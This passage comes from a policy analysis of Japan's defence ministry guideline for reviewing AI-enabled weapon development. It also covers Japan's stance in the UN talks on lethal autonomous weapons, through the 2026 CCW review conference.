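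Under B-4, designers must document their data, algorithms and methods so that others can verify them later. They must also name the person accountable within the development organisation, which includes the companies involved. If the system made a bad proposal during a test flight, investigators could then look for the training pictures that caused it and would know whom to ask.

B-5 covers reliability and is the broadest of the five. The project must use several measures of performance, consider data that resemble real operations, and protect the software against attack. The AI must not make the equipment connected to it less reliable. The panel could learn little from a high average accuracy about how the AI performs in fog or against decoys, so the ministry's appendix also suggests measuring speed, uncertainty and resistance to deliberate deception. One of its suggested tools marks inputs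 outside the software's normal range, and the aircraft could use such a warning to withhold a proposal.

B-6 requires a safety mechanism against malfunctions and serious accidents, such as one that locks the weapons when a sensor fails. Under B-7, reviewers check whether the project has considered measures to keep the equipment within legal and internal rules when in use. One such measure would be a map of protected sites that the software may never propose as targets. B-7 is weak for the last legal check on a weapon because it only requires the project to have considered such measures.

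The ministry does not specify what happens to a prototype that fails Requirement B. Since the reviews come before design approval, testing and operation, the ministry could withhold permission for the next stage. Its only commitment to cancel applies to projects that fail the legal and policy review.

The forecasting program needs neither review. Its project office checks the same seven technical requirements at ordinary progress meetings. This seems proportionate because a faulty forecast would not cause an unlawful attack. A forecast based on peacetime consumption could still leave the base short of fuel in a crisis, which is a good reason to test it on other data.

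### Comparing the paper with the guideline

Most of what Japan proposed in 2024 has a counterpart in the guideline.

| 2024 working paper | Guideline | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| No research, development or operation of weapons whose use is illegal | A-1 | Close for development; operation lies outside |
| No lethal autonomous weapons completely without human involvement | A-2 | Almost the same wording |
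| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | No specific test | Missing as a named requirement |
| Predictable and reliable effects | B-5 | Close, without fixed thresholds |
| Clear human responsibility | B-1, B-4 | Good for design; no procedure for investigating attacks |
| Less bias, and safeguards against unintended results | B-3, B-6 | Close |
| Legal review from study to employment | Legal and policy review | Covers new development projects |

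The missing limits are the most surprising difference, because Japan called them "particularly important" in 2024 and engineers can build them in. They are also not unique to Japan and its allies. 有本真由 (2025) notes in *軍事AIに関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介* that the GGE's report of May 2023 contains the same limits, and that China and Russia took part.

The guideline recognisably covers all the other development measures in Article 1 of the draft articles, including testing, legal review and reducing both kinds of bias. A reviewer could still ask for a time limit under A-1's question on precautions, or treat a self-destruct device as a safety mechanism under B-6. But a company that reads only the list of requirements would not learn that Japan considers such limits especially important. The ministry could fix this by adding a question to the table for B-6.

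The guideline has another gap because it defines AI as machine learning. Japan argued in 2024 that states should discuss weapon systems and not particular technologies, yet the ministry's procedure covers only one technology. A drone might circle until it detects a radar signal from a stored list, then dive at the transmitter. Such a drone selects and attacks a target by itself, but if it contains no machine learning, the guideline gives officials no procedure for checking it.

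The guideline's reviews also don't cover weapons that Japan buys from abroad. The ministry writes that it will not introduce illegal equipment from any source, but it requires the reviews only for its own research and development, and in principle only for projects that build prototypes. In its wider 2024 AI policy, the ministry promised to confirm legality when it "researches and introduces" AI-based equipment, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets*. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Japan cites in its working paper, also requires states to review the weapons they acquire. So a purchased version of the invented aircraft should still get a legal review, but nobody would have to ask the questions in B-3 or B-5 about its training data.

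A similar problem arises during operation, because software can change after the last review. The ministry recommends that military units try out prototypes and take over risk management once they can handle it. In the Japanese appendix, the ministry quotes a B-5 question that covers the effects of retraining the AI during operation, but that part is missing from the actual list of B-5 questions and from the English translation. It may be left over from a draft. Restoring it would at least make designers think about retraining before they hand over the aircraft.

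The ministry handles projects that were already under way in June 2025 case by case. It can no longer review them before they start, but it could still apply the later milestones. This gap will close as those projects end, while the other gaps will remain until the ministry changes the guideline.

### Who checks the ministry

Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which The Japan Times identified as a challenge to the objectivity and reliability of the process.

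Under the guideline, the office that runs a project reviews it only if the project is low-risk. The legal and policy reviewers must include legal experts and the responsible departments, and the technical panel consults outside AI experts "as necessary". In the Ministry of Defense's slides, those experts appear to be the only private-sector participants.

This arrangement falls well short of independent review. The legal experts may be ministry employees, and the outside specialists only advise. The technical panel presumably decides when to consult them, so it may not do so when it has overlooked a problem. Secrecy is a fair reason not to publish the design of a combat aircraft, but the ministry could give a few outsiders security clearance and a vote.

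The screening also depends on what companies disclose, and B-4 gives officials grounds to ask a company for its data and algorithms. The ministry does not explain in the guideline what happens if the company refuses, and it may not want to press hard. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, argues that the guideline is also meant to attract companies and academics, many of whom have long hesitated to work with Japan's defence institutions. A firm may hesitate again if it has to hand over its most valuable training data. Contracts that let reviewers inspect the data without keeping a copy might help.

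As of early December 2026, the ministry appears not to have published the result of any review, whether an approval or a cancellation. There may be few results, since Hinata-Yamaguchi found in March 2026 that most of Japan's progress on defence AI had been in institutions and procedures. The ministry could publish how many projects it has reviewed and cancelled without revealing anything about their designs.

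## Why Japan asks for effective rules rather than binding ones

Requirement A-2 is ministry policy. No treaty obliges Japan to keep it, and Japan has not pressed for one in Geneva. In its 2024 working paper, Japan wrote that the talks should produce "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". Japan thinks a rule on LAWS works only if the states with the most advanced weapons accept it. Governments usually make a rule binding so that others will follow it, but Japan considers those states' acceptance more important than the rule's legal form.

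### The argument from consensus

The pieces of this argument are spread over the 2024 paper and several later statements. Put together, they run roughly as follows.

1. Rules on LAWS are effective only if they are universal, so states with advanced technology have to help write them.
2. Those states already belong to the CCW.
3. In a dangerous security environment, states are most likely to follow rules that they have all agreed to.
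4. States should therefore write the rules in the CCW, by consensus.
5. Whether the rules are legally binding is secondary.

Japan has kept to most of this since. In October 2025 its disarmament ambassador, Ichikawa (2025), called the GGE "the most appropriate venue". A month later Japan (2025) told the CCW's parties that they should keep working there on effective rules, so that states everywhere would implement IHL. On 7 September 2026 Ichikawa (2026) noted that the CCW's 128 parties include "major players" and asked for "rules that can command consensus".

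Japan wrote only that consensus is "key" to effectiveness in a dangerous environment, so the explanation here is partly a reconstruction. Presumably, a government with a hostile neighbour won't give up a useful weapon to comply with a rule it opposed.

The last step does not follow from the others. States can agree by consensus on a binding rule, as the CCW's parties did in 1995 with the protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. Japan's argument for non-binding rules also requires the premise that some major powers would refuse a binding text. That forecast is safe enough for now, but if the United States and Russia changed their positions, the same argument would support a binding protocol.

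In 2024 Japan suggested codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations to make progress. Its 2025 and September 2026 statements leave out the remark about legal bindingness, and Ichikawa's wording would fit either a protocol or a code of conduct. Japan may have become more flexible, or it may just have avoided the subject before a difficult conference.

### Japan among the other positions

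About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Seven of these countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed in November 2026 that the GGE spend 25 days in 2027 negotiating a new protocol.

A second group wants to start negotiating and leaves the legal form open. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 states that considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". An "instrument" can be a treaty or something weaker, so governments that had not endorsed a treaty could sign the statement.

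The version that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the CCW's parties that November lists 42 parties and two observers as supporters, and Japan is not among them. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counts 46 states across this version and the September one in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), so two states apparently supported only the September version. Japan is unlikely to be one of them, but the November list cannot rule it out.

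By 4 September 2026 the same count had reached 76 states, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. It is unconfirmed whether Japan had joined them, but three days later Ichikawa called for the parties to "continue our discussions" and did not mention negotiations, which suggests that it had not.

According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued for a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November 2026 because states could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. American officials also thought nobody had shown that LAWS needed new legal limits. Russia opposed binding rules too. Türkiye went further than the American paper. Its delegate told the GGE in September that the group's work should not even serve as a step towards a binding instrument, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

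Japan's position on legal form is closest to that of the United States, its ally and its partner on the draft articles. But in its statements Japan argues only that rules need not be binding, which is a weaker claim than that they should not be. It could therefore accept a binding protocol without contradicting itself if the major powers did.

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. A year earlier the General Assembly had asked them only to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the draft, and 日本時事新聞 reported that China abstained. Japan therefore did not vote against it, but it is unconfirmed whether Japan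 voted in favour, abstained or did not vote. Its vote might have shown how far it would go, though a vote in favour would have been broadly consistent with its position, since the draft kept the work in the CCW.

### Two more years of drafting

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. The group only narrowly reached agreement. On the last day, the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and called the delegates back for 7:30 p.m.

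The report contains the "elements" of a future instrument. They include a description of LAWS, a requirement of control and human judgment, and limits on operations, all familiar from the rolling text. They also include measures against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models.

According to the UN transcript, the chair stated for the record before the adoption that the group understood its description of LAWS to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. This understanding goes against Japan's 2019 suggestion that the talks focus on weapons designed to kill people directly.

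Ichikawa nevertheless praised the report as a "remarkable outcome". But Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The ICRC objected that the GGE had mostly confirmed general principles of IHL and had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions. It added that a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but was left out of the final text.

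The Seventh Review Conference, where the CCW's parties had to decide what to do with the elements, opened in Geneva on 16 November. It was due to end on the 20th but finished after four in the morning on the 21st. The parties endorsed the elements and gave the GGE two more years to write the instrument itself.

According to 日本時事新聞's detailed summary of the conference's final document, the GGE is to continue working by consensus on an instrument whose legal nature remains open. The mandate does not use the word "negotiate". In a report due in 2028, the GGE must recommend what form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

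The parties compromised on the timetable. The United States had proposed ten meeting days a year and a first version by the end of 2029, and another proposal was for 15 days a year and a draft protocol in 2028. The parties chose ten days a year and the 2028 date. The GGE will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

The result suits Japan because the talks stay in the CCW, work by consensus and can still end in either kind of rule. It is unclear whether Japan did much to bring this about. Its delegation attended, but 日本時事新聞 found no published record of what it said.

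### Vetoes, and treaties without the major powers

Critics of consensus had plenty of evidence by the end of that week. The Express Tribune reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The parties never adopted an agenda.

In *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Varella (2025) described a November 2025 meeting that the parties had cut from three days to one and that lasted 31 minutes. She recalled that states had blocked earlier debates by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or to let observers take part.

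Japan's best reply is that outvoting Russia would not bind Russia. A majority can quickly adopt a text in New York, but the states that voted against it will go on building the weapons they want. The GGE, working by consensus with the United States and Russia taking part, did agree in September 2026 on limits to targets, duration and area.

The reply is an argument against majority voting, but not against letting willing states go ahead. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government can avoid the obligation without blocking the protocol. Blocking it stops other governments from accepting the obligation within the CCW. Some observers and former officers therefore told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention.

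States have banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions through treaties that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Japan supports both treaties. It held the presidency of the mine ban treaty's annual meeting in 2025, and Ichikawa put Japan's spending on mine and cluster munition work at more than 73 million dollars in fiscal year 2024, across 28 countries and regions. This support is hard to reconcile with the view that a rule needs the major powers to be effective.

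Japan could answer that a treaty on mines or cluster munitions does some good even when the biggest armies stay away, because there are fields to clear and injured people to treat, while a treaty on LAWS would have to work almost entirely through restraint in battle. Japan could also point to recent setbacks. In a working paper for their review conference, the parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) acknowledged that one state had withdrawn and that there had been new transfers and use of the weapons. These setbacks show that legal force does not guarantee that a rule will survive a worsening security environment, but they are a poor argument for voluntary rules, which a government worried about its security could abandon even more easily.

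日本時事新聞 defended Japan's position on grounds of national interest. North Korea and Russia voted against the October draft and China abstained, so a protocol without them would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. This argument is serious for the regulatory tier, because limits on duration or area would apply to weapons that Japan wants to use. It is much weaker for prohibitions, because Japan's pledge already applies whatever its neighbours do, and a treaty against the same weapons would take away little more than its freedom to change its mind.

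### What could change in the guideline

In the guideline, the ministry leaves itself free to change A-2, its current policy, in response to new ideas from international discussions, even if those ideas aren't legally binding. A voluntary code from the GGE could therefore lead to a change in A-2 at least as quickly as a protocol could, and probably sooner, because states wouldn't have to ratify it.

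A-1 is different because it requires compliance with international and domestic law. The ministry can reword the five questions it asks reviewers, but it can't change the legal obligations they refer to. Those change when Japan joins a new treaty, when the Diet passes a law, or when there is a change in customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as legal duties.

| Possible result in Geneva | Effect on A-1 | Effect on A-2 |
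|---|---|---|
| Non-binding instrument | No new law, though reviewers could use it to interpret their questions | The ministry may adopt its ideas |
| Protocol that Japan joins | New obligations apply once it is in force for Japan | Partly redundant if the protocol contains the same ban |
| Protocol that Japan does not join | No new treaty obligation | The ministry may still borrow from it |
| No agreement in 2028 | No change | The ministry may keep or revise it |

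If Japan joined a protocol banning lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, the ban would be legally binding, and the ministry could no longer relax it by issuing a new version of the guideline. Until then, the ministry can loosen A-2 as well as tighten it. It might loosen A-2 if, for instance, better machines weakened Japan's doubts about whether such weapons can comply with IHL. Even if the ministry dropped A-2 altogether, a project would still have to satisfy A-1's questions on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

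The ministry could also tighten A-2 without waiting for 2028. Japan has welcomed the GGE's report, and officials could turn the elements' existing limits on targets, duration and area into review questions.

Some of those elements may belong under A-1 instead. Türkiye's delegate said in September that wherever the text uses "must", it only restates duties that each state already has. If Japan agrees, its reviewers should already be checking the corresponding points as legal requirements under A-1, which the ministry cannot relax. If Japan thinks some of these duties are new, the ministry can choose whether to adopt those under A-2. The GGE has to take up a similar question by 2028, because its mandate includes considering whether IHL needs codifying and developing. Codifying existing duties would make A-1 clearer but no stricter, while new duties would add to it only if they became binding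 on Japan.
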